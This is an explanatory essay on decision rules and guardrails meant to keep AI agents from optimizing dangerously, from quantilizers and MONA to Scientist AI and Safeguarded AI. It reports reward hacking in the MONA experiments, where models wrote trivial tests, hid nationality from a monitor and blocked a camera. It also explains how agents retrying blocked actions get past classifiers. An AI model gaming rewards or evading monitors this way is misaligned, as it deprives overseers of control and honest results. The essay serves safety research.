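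Scientific American reported that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, compares the laboratory to Waymo's self-driving cars, because researchers set the objective and the AI does the driving. People mainly prepared and loaded the materials, and software checked that each experiment was properly specified before the robots ran it. This check can catch incomplete instructions, but it doesn't assess whether the experiment is a good idea.

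Speed is one reason for leaving so much to the AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* explains that automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. Reviewing 5,000 reactions at one minute each would take a scientist more than 80 hours. People can realistically approve the goal, the ingredients and the permitted quantities, but not every experiment.

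This arrangement let GPT-5 search hard for cheap recipes with little risk to anyone, because the reactions at Ginkgo took place in small containers and involved no living cells that could escape and multiply. The search optimized cost per gram, so it might have favored recipes that work well only for the protein being measured. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. The same freedom would be much more dangerous in a laboratory that worked with viruses, where a single bad experiment could do permanent harm.

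Automation has spread to other fields. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Their builders mostly want to save labor. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes the aim as having robots take over researchers' most laborious and time-consuming tasks.

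Riddle also quotes Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, who said it was "really wild" the first time she saw a laboratory notebook entry that the model had written. If people review experiments only afterward, by reading such entries, they depend on the AI's account of what it did and why. They could check that account against the instrument readings and the record of commands sent to the robots.

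## How can an agent choose mildly from a strong world model?

To compare decision rules that an agent with a strong world model could use, suppose the gardening robot has five plans for ridding a greenhouse of aphids. The last is to build a second AI, a stronger optimizer that would search for the surest way to eliminate the aphids and then carry it out.

| Plan | Chance of success | Damage | How often gardeners choose it | Chance of success in a cautious model | Overseer's rating |
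|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ladybirds | 0.90 | $0 | 30% | 0.88 | 7 |
| Spray soapy water | 0.96 | $10 | 60% | 0.94 | 9 |
| Spray a strong pesticide | 0.98 | $500 | 9% | 0.93 | 5 |
| Fumigate the whole greenhouse | 0.99 | $5,000 | 0.99% | 0.90 | 3 |
| Build a stronger optimizer | 0.999 | $1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.20 | 1 |

The robot's score measures only success, not the damage. The "cautious model" is a second, less probable world model in which unfamiliar plans tend to fail. The overseer's rating, out of 10, is a person's opinion of the plan before anyone tries it.

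A maximizer builds the stronger optimizer, because that plan has the highest chance of success.

### Satisficers and reflective stability

A satisficer checks the plans one at a time and takes the first with at least a 0.95 chance of success. Four of the five qualify, so if it checks them in random order, it has a one in four chance of building the stronger optimizer. If its designers put familiar plans first, it sprays soapy water instead.

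Telling the robot to prefer plans that take little effort might make things worse, because the easiest way to get a job done is often to hand it to another AI. In his Arbital entry on mild optimization, Yudkowsky remarks that a sufficiently advanced human would also get lazy at some point and build an AI.

Yudkowsky calls this a problem of reflective stability. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would not switch to a different rule or build an agent that follows one. A satisficer may be as willing to build a maximizer as to build another satisficer. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* makes a similar claim in its title.

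A better world model can make the problem worse. A robot that knows little about software might give the fifth plan a 0.3 chance of working and reject it, while one that knows how to build AI systems would correctly estimate 0.999. It could know this without knowing what the new AI would do, just as a chess beginner can predict that she will lose to a grandmaster without predicting the moves. As its knowledge improves, a robot may therefore learn that delegation works before it learns what damage delegation would cause.

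Designers could forbid the robot to build AI systems, but no sharp line separates delegation from other actions. Yudkowsky points out that even installing a thermostat adds a little optimization to the world. He would prefer to count a new system's optimization against the robot's own limit, so that it could build only systems as mild as itself. That would require a way to measure how hard a system optimizes.

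### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits such harm by the following procedure:

1. Estimate how often a trusted worker would choose each plan. This is the base distribution.
2. Rank the plans by score.
3. Starting from the top, keep plans until their base probabilities add up to q.
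4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 0.1, the robot chooses among the top three plans in the table, because their base probabilities add up to exactly 10 percent. It sprays the strong pesticide 90 percent of the time, fumigates 9.9 percent of the time and builds the optimizer 0.1 percent of the time.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula for the quantilizer in which no plan's probability exceeds its base probability divided by q. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, P is the base distribution and costs are never negative, then

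Expected cost = Σ Q(plan) × cost(plan) ≤ Σ (P(plan) / q) × cost(plan) = (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

The gardeners cause $200.50 of damage on average, so the quantilizer can cause at most ten times that on average, or $2,005. Its expected damage is $1,945, more than half of it from the one in 1,000 chance that it builds the optimizer. With q at 0.5, it would spray soapy water 80 percent of the time, and its expected damage would fall to $397. Its chance of success would fall only from 0.981 to 0.964.

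A quantilizer is less likely than a maximizer to delegate its task to an optimizer, because with q at 0.1 it can choose to build one at most ten times as often as gardeners do. This protection weakens with repeated use. If the robot treated 1,000 greenhouses, it would have a 63 percent chance of building at least one optimizer. The bound also limits useful plans. If gardeners would discover a harmless cure for aphids once in a million attempts, the quantilizer would try it at most once in 100,000.

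*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted distribution comes from. Records of human work are the obvious source, but people now hand many jobs to AI agents. If gardeners delegated 5 percent of the time, the quantilizer would build the optimizer half the time.

A learned imitation of gardeners may also be wrong about what they would do in unfamiliar situations. If the imitation gave the optimizer a probability of 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the quantilizer would choose the optimizer 10 percent of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a related method, which penalizes an agent during training for departing from an imitation of people. It finds that this tends to amplify the imitation's simple behaviors instead of the humanlike ones. The paper proposes a more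 pessimistic imitator, but nobody yet knows how to compute one efficiently, so it remains untested.

Language models offer some evidence about milder selection. In best-of-N, a common method, a model drafts N answers and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. No answer can become more than N times as likely as it was in a single draft, so the same kind of bound on harm applies, with N in place of 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too strongly with an imperfect reward inevitably makes the results worse. In its tests, methods that limited how strongly they selected significantly outperformed plain best-of-N. But these systems choose between texts by a learned score, without using a world model to predict what a plan will cause.

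### Aiming for a range

An aspiration-based agent tries to bring the expected result into a target range rather than maximize it. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) developed an algorithm for this in the SatisfIA project and described it in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. A target can combine several measures. In one of their examples, an agent has to buy ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each.

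The algorithm first works out which results are still possible from each situation. It then picks a candidate action, by any method its designers like, and adds other actions to balance it so that the average result falls within the target. After each action, it adjusts the target to what is still achievable and repeats.

Suppose the greenhouse target is a chance of success between 0.95 and 0.97. Soapy water meets it, and the stronger optimizer exceeds it. But the target applies to the average chance of success, so the robot could also meet it by building the optimizer 70 percent of the time and releasing ladybirds otherwise. The designers could add a second target, such as average damage of at most $20. The robot would then have to use soapy water at least 80 percent of the time, and could build the optimizer in fewer than one in 50,000 tries. Unlike the quantilizer's bound, this limit covers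 only damage that someone has thought to measure.

The first target alone would not stop the robot from delegating to a stronger optimizer, even if the robot could not mix plans. Such an optimizer could be as good at hitting a range as at reaching a maximum, so the robot might build one to keep the chance of success at 0.96.

Dima and colleagues therefore suggest further criteria for choosing among acceptable actions. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. In a world without chance, where every choice leads to a different outcome, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of possible paths. A position with 1,024 possible paths has a disordering potential of 10 bits. Building an optimizer might give the robot a much higher disordering potential. The researchers would make such actions less likely without ruling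 them out, because minimizing a safety measure is also hard optimization.

The algorithm still does some hard optimization, although the agent doesn't carry out the extreme policies it finds. With one measure, the algorithm computes the policies with the highest and lowest totals to find the range of possible results. Calculating disordering potential likewise requires finding the most disruptive policy.

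People also have to decide what counts as enough. According to *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026), the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of how people adjust their aspirations does not explain where their initial aspirations come from. Designers can avoid this question in software by setting the initial targets themselves.

Dima and colleagues report early experiments with a single measure, which suggest that an agent could learn the policies it needs by trial and error. They did not test the method with a learned world model, whose errors could affect both the targets and the safety criteria.

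### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take a different approach. Their agent maximizes, but it assumes the worst:

1. Rank the world models by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total.
2. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
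3. Compare the best of these worst cases with a guess at what a human mentor would achieve. If the mentor seems likely to do much better, let the mentor act.
4. Otherwise, follow the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.80 to the model behind the table's second column and 0.15 to the cautious model. If β is 0.9, the robot has to consider both models. Soapy water has the best worst case, at 0.94, so the robot chooses it.

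Learning more can remove this caution. If evidence raises the probability of the first model to 0.95, that model alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the probability. The robot then ignores the model that made it cautious and builds the stronger optimizer.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a large enough β prevents this. One possible world model is identical to the true one except that all rewards drop to zero once anyone builds an optimizer. Until someone does, both models fit the evidence equally well, so learning doesn't change their relative weights. If the extra rule takes 20 bits to describe, the model containing it has about a millionth of the true model's weight. A robot with β slightly above 0.999999 would always have to consider that model, and would never be the first to build an optimizer.

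The theorem applies to any event in a class that the designers choose in advance, even if they could not describe the particular event they want to prevent. They can make it as likely as they want that the agent will never be the first to cause such an event. But if the mentor causes one, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause it again. The same caution keeps the agent from trying new things that might be good until the mentor has tried them. Like Mentee, the agent eventually does about as well as its mentor or better, and asks for help less and less often.

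The exact agent would take far too much computation to build, but weaker versions work with learned systems. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) describes a planner that draws several candidate world models from its beliefs at each step and uses one of the most pessimistic predictions. The paper proves that this is equivalent to planning with beliefs that give extra weight to bad outcomes. If the planner draws five models and uses the most pessimistic prediction, a model at the 10th percentile of predicted outcomes gets 6,561 times the weight of one at the 90th. This protects against errors on which the models disagree, but not against a plan that all the models correctly predict will succeed, such as delegating to a competent optimizer.

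*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested pessimism in a learned reward model. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model did much better when a penalty kept it close to its original behavior, but with a pessimistic reward model it did better without the penalty. Hard optimization can therefore be safe from at least some errors if the reward model is pessimistic enough, which is evidence against the view that an agent must always choose mildly.

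### An agent in a sealed room

An agent can also optimize hard, but only for near-term reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It maximizes only the reward from the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero.

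BoMAI would recommend soapy water, because the operator gives that plan the highest rating. Getting someone to build an optimizer outside wouldn't increase its reward, because all its rewards for the episode would be fixed by then. But if the idea of a stronger optimizer impressed the operator, BoMAI would recommend one, and the operator could build it after leaving. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might also give convincing but wrong answers.

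BoMAI also needs the right beliefs. It might suspect that someone could change the computer's record of its rewards after the door opens, and nothing it has seen would rule this out. It could then have a reason to trick the operator into changing the record. To prevent this, its prior gives less weight to world models that need more memory during an episode.

The researchers assume that a model takes more memory if it also tracks how outside events affect the rewards. Under this assumption, they prove that a severe enough penalty makes it almost certain that BoMAI will eventually plan with a harmless model. They do not show how long this takes. As indirect evidence for the assumption, they found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. BoMAI would take far too much computation to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside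 many alternatives.

### Approval one step at a time

Google DeepMind has tested a more practical short-sighted design. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives it credit only for

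reward now + the overseer's approval now

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run. The agent can thus learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. When given a sorting problem after about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher rewards, but the code written by models trained with MONA did better on thorough tests the models had not seen.

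In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that used only the finances could average at most 0.4. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher because it had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

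In the third experiment, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in a grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect two rewards. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera. With MONA's one-step horizon and good approval, it pushed in one box and stopped. The agent planned with the exact rules of the grid, so the experiment is a small test of a limited decision rule on a perfect world model. None of the three experiments used a learned world model for planning.

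The approval must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. In the greenhouse example, an overseer who rates plans in advance would steer the robot toward soapy water. If she waited to see whether the aphids were gone, building the optimizer would earn the best rating.

MONA protects against delegation only if the overseer can recognize it. Starting another AI may take a single command, and MONA doesn't protect against a harmful action that earns a high reward in one step. Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA removes the incentive for longer schemes but doesn't guarantee that a model won't carry one out. The model might do so by accident, or because its character leads it to.

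The method also somewhat reduces performance. The researchers doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. However, they prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In early 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for existing systems, partly because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. The case in which Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor makes that reliance on monitoring less reassuring.

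*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favors limited horizons over satisficers and quantilizers because limiting the horizon need not reduce performance on short tasks. That advantage is smaller for scientific research, where the benefits of a step may not appear for years and the overseer has to judge its value without seeing the result.

### Full optimization under constraints

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, wants to combine a strong world model with full optimization. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes an AI that receives a target state and searches its world model for a sequence of actions that leads there. In his wider proposal, objective-driven AI, designers also build in constraints that every plan must satisfy.

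With a limit of $1,000 on predicted damage, such a robot would choose the strong pesticide, the plan within that limit most likely to succeed. With a limit of $10,000, it would fumigate. It accepts more predicted damage, up to the limit, whenever that raises its chance of success, even when soapy water would do. Either limit would rule out the stronger optimizer, but only if the robot predicted the damage correctly. That prediction is probably the least reliable in the table, because the robot would have to foresee what a more capable system would do.

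LeCun also disagrees with Cohen and Hutter about how an agent should act when it is uncertain. LeCun suggests that an AI that is unsure what an action will do should try it, observe the result and correct its model. The pessimistic agent would avoid many of these actions or leave them to its mentor. LeCun's approach would teach the robot more, but even one trial of the fifth plan could do unacceptable harm.

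He also wants world models to leave out details they can't predict, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. This makes prediction easier, but a constraint can't protect anything the model leaves out, such as individual bees.

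## Can a strong predictor be used to veto an agent's actions?

If the constraint is inside the planner, as LeCun proposes, the planner judges its own plans. Designers could instead use a separate guardrail, which never chooses actions and only blocks those it predicts will do too much harm. Bengio's conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* proposes using Scientist AI this way, to reject dangerous inputs and outputs of untrusted AI agents. The gardening robot could then search without limit for a way to kill aphids, and the guardrail would reject its plan to build a stronger optimizer.

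### The guardrail rule

The rule that Bengio and colleagues give for Scientist AI compares releasing an answer with staying silent. The designers name a harm, and the predictor estimates its probability in both cases. The rule then calculates

Rise in log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( s / (1 − s) )

where p is the probability of the harm if the system releases the answer, and s is the probability if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer if the rise is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose.

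Suppose the harm is an explosion at a chemical plant. If the answer would raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-odds rise by 0.69, from −6.91 to −6.21. With α = 0.5, the guardrail withholds the answer.

Both estimates take the question into account. An engineer who asks about a leaking valve probably works at a plant that is already in trouble, but that trouble raises both estimates, so it doesn't count against answering her.

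Because the rule uses log-odds, it allows smaller absolute increases in probability for rare harms than for likely ones. With α = 0.5, an answer may raise a probability of 0.001 to at most about 0.0016, but one of 0.5 to 0.62. The rule can therefore permit an answer that adds 12 percentage points of risk in an already dangerous situation.

### How small risks add up

An answer that adds 0.01 to the log-odds of an explosion easily passes, since it raises a probability of 0.001 to just 0.00101. But if the system releases a thousand such answers and their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, and the probability goes from 0.001 to about 0.96. If each answer added just under 0.5, 14 answers would make an explosion more likely than not.

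The rule doesn't catch this because it compares each answer with staying silent on that one question. After 500 small answers, the probability of an explosion is already about 0.13, and the guardrail uses this as the baseline for the next answer.

This is why Bengio and colleagues' definition of a dangerous predictor uses a separate limit for the whole deployment. Even a perfect predictor that follows the rule for single answers could still exceed this limit, so designers must check or assume, for each deployment, that it won't.

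One option is to divide the permitted rise in log-odds equally among the answers. If the log-odds may rise by 0.69 over 1,000 answers, each answer may add 0.00069. The predictor would then have to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0010007, which is probably far beyond any real system. Another option is a running budget, from which the system subtracts the estimated risk of each answer. Harmless answers would then use none of the budget, but small errors in the estimates could still accumulate. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to later work.

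However, the effects of separate answers might not simply add up. Repeating the same advice may do no further harm, while the two halves of a password are harmful only when both are revealed. The guardrail could catch the second half if it took earlier answers into account, which the design allows but doesn't require.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports simulations in which an agent repeatedly chose among actions, some of which could kill it. Even a guardrail that used the true risks often let the agent die if it allowed a risk of up to 10 percent per action, because such risks soon add up over repeated actions. With a low enough threshold, the agent almost never died.

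Another guardrail in these simulations had to learn the risks, and used the most pessimistic of the theories it considered plausible. It overestimated the risk of most actions. But when it considered only a few theories, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing harm. So a guardrail can overestimate risk on average and still underestimate the risk of the most dangerous actions.

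### Saying what counts as harm

Designers can describe the harm in ordinary language, but ordinary language is ambiguous. Suppose a guardrail oversees an AI that closes valves to find a leak in a town's water pipes, and the harm is "damage to the water supply". The predictor assigns probability 0.8 to this meaning contamination and 0.2 to it meaning an interruption. Closing a certain valve would leave the risk of contamination at 0.001 but raise the risk of an interruption from 0.01 to 0.5. The probability of harm, averaged over the two meanings, would rise from about 0.003 to 0.1, an increase of 3.7 in log-odds. The guardrail therefore blocks the action, even though it raises the risk of harm only under the less likely meaning.

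*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a stricter rule, which would also block an action if it could plausibly cause harm under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This would block a larger number of useful actions too. Neither rule helps with a harm that no reasonable interpretation of the goals covers.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their own definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and not the predictor's training. This is a good reply when the guardrail checks the predictor's own answers, since nothing is searching for loopholes in the definition. The reply is weaker when the guardrail oversees another agent, which may search hard for actions the definition fails to cover.

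### When silence is not safe

The rule also treats doing nothing as the cautious choice. Suppose a self-driving car is drifting toward a wall. It has a 0.90 chance of crashing if the guardrail blocks its next command, a 0.85 chance if it swerves into the next lane, and a 0.01 chance if it brakes. If the car proposes to swerve, the rule permits it because swerving is slightly safer than doing nothing. The rule doesn't compare swerving with braking, so it is too permissive when doing nothing is dangerous.

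Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agents need another cautious default when inaction is risky. If the car's default were to brake, the guardrail would compare 0.85 with 0.01 and block the swerve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests handing control to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower limits. Someone would have to design and test such a fallback for each kind of task.

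### Agents that try again

A blocked agent usually proposes something else. If it keeps proposing harmful actions until one passes, it is searching for actions that the predictor wrongly approves, whether or not it intends to.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks each action. According to the website gu-log (2026), Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. If each harmful action independently had a 17 percent chance of passing, an agent that tried ten would have an 84 percent chance of getting at least one through.

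Designers could limit the number of attempts and then call in a person. With three attempts, the agent's chance of getting a harmful action through would fall to 43 percent. Designers could also treat each block as evidence that the agent is harmful. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is trying to do harm. At the classifier's error rates, a harmful action is about 200 times as likely to be blocked as an ordinary one. One block would raise the probability that the agent is harmful from 0.001 to about 0.17, and a second would raise it to about 0.98. In practice the second block would be weaker evidence than this, because a harmless agent that triggers one false alarm may well trigger another when it retries the same task. Even so, an agent that needs many attempts will probably attract attention before it succeeds.

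Designers could also stop telling the agent why the guardrail blocked an action, because a harmful agent could use the explanation to find a gap in the guardrail. But explanations also help a well-meaning agent find a safe alternative. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a guardrail's decisions the same but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text. The agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points out of 100, but its task completion score fell by 10.5.

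Finally, designers could give the agent a mild decision rule, which would put less pressure on the guardrail.

### Demanding a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a stricter veto than Scientist AI's guardrail, which relies on an estimate of the risk. Their veto uses a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier lets an AI system act only if there is a proof that the system will meet the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it won't.

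One kind of proof gives every state of a system a danger score V. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every harmful state. If the AI's way of controlling the system never lets the expected score rise from one step to the next, then

P(ever reaching a harmful state) ≤ V(starting state)

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with $1, can't borrow and plays only fair or losing games. Her chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. Likewise, if a power grid's battery starts with a danger score of 0.001, the chance that it will overheat is at most 0.001, however long it runs. A proof of this kind solves the problem of accumulated risk, at least within the world model.

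An agent can't get a false statement past a sound verifier by trying repeatedly, because false statements have no valid proofs. However hard the agent searches for a proof, the program that checks it stays small and simple. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that such a checker is much harder to game than ordinary software tests, because the AI has to prove that its code is correct in all cases.

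But the proof depends on the world model and the specification being accurate. If the model leaves out coolant leaks, the limit of 0.001 doesn't apply to a leaking battery. An agent that searches hard may also exploit such a gap, as planners exploit errors in learned world models.

A system can partly protect itself against errors in its model by checking whether its sensor readings match the model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes designs that combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that the whole combination is safe. Switching to the backup controller is also a better default than doing nothing. This approach works best for machines and software. Nobody has a mathematical model that could be used to prove how a society would react to an AI's advice.

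### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple's ideas led to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

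In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a stage of machine learning research planned for the programme, because general-purpose AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million for that stage to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

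According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code on millions of Android devices.

This is a narrower goal than a veto over powerful AI, but there is better evidence that it can be achieved. In an earlier US military research programme, formally verified software, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. However, engineers can specify precisely what a kernel must do, which is much harder for an instruction such as "don't harm anyone".

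### How well guardrails perform

The predictive guardrails tested so far are ordinary language models asked to predict consequences, not predictors trained like Scientist AI. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) uses one to oversee an agent that operates a computer. Before each action, the guardrail predicts its immediate and long-term effects and compares them with written safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the guardrail returns an explanation and the agent tries again.

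On OS-Harm, a set of tasks with opportunities for misbehavior and hidden attacks, the agent followed the rules in 99 percent of tasks, up from 87 percent. On WASP, which tests whether instructions planted on websites can hijack an agent, it followed the rules in 98 percent, up from 55 percent. The agent also completed more tasks on both.

These results are impressive, but they are only weak evidence that long-range prediction produced them. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent already followed the rules 93 percent of the time without a guardrail, and the improvement to 100 percent amounts to about three tasks. When Chen and colleagues tested guardrails on individual steps in WASP, their own was right 90.6 percent of the time and flagged 4.5 percent of safe steps. A model that judged only the current step was right 89.4 percent of the time and flagged 2.5 percent of them. The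 researchers also assumed that the agent itself was not malicious, so they didn't test one that was trying to get past the guardrail.

Performance also varies greatly between tests. On *OSGuard* (2026), another set of computer actions, a guardrail based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 60 percent accurate.

Zhao and colleagues tested four agents with and without a predictive guardrail on HarnessAudit, a set of digital work tasks with limits on what agents may access or share, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. In each test, the same model served as both agent and predictor. Each cell gives the result without the guardrail, then with it.

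| Model | HarnessAudit safety score | HarnessAudit completion score | IS-Bench tasks confirmed as completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23% → 22% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20% → 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 28% → 26% |

The guardrail made every agent safer on the digital tasks, but only one agent completed more household tasks safely. It also made the models process about six times as much text on the digital tasks and three times as much on the household tasks. When agents could consult the predictor but ignore its advice, two became safer and two became less safe on the digital tasks.

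In another test, Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so the guardrail blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be dangerous. The Qwen agent's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a high safety score is not very informative without the completion score.

The researchers also replaced the predictions with the actual results of trying each action in a copy of the environment. The Qwen agent's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the predictions. Knowing what the next action would do was not enough to prevent later violations.

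However, several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next action, although their overall accuracy remained fairly stable. Accuracy can hide this failure because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a guardrail that approves everything is 95 percent accurate. *DreamGuard* (2026) therefore uses a more demanding measure, how often a guardrail intervenes before the first hazardous step.

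An imperfect guardrail may still be better than human approval. The website Hyrax reports a test in which Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, while human testers caught 143. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests for approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most of its subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

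But the same classifier did far worse in a stress test that used instructions of varying specificity for tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. Of the 253 actions in the test, 93 never reached the classifier, and it missed 70 percent of the harmful actions that did.
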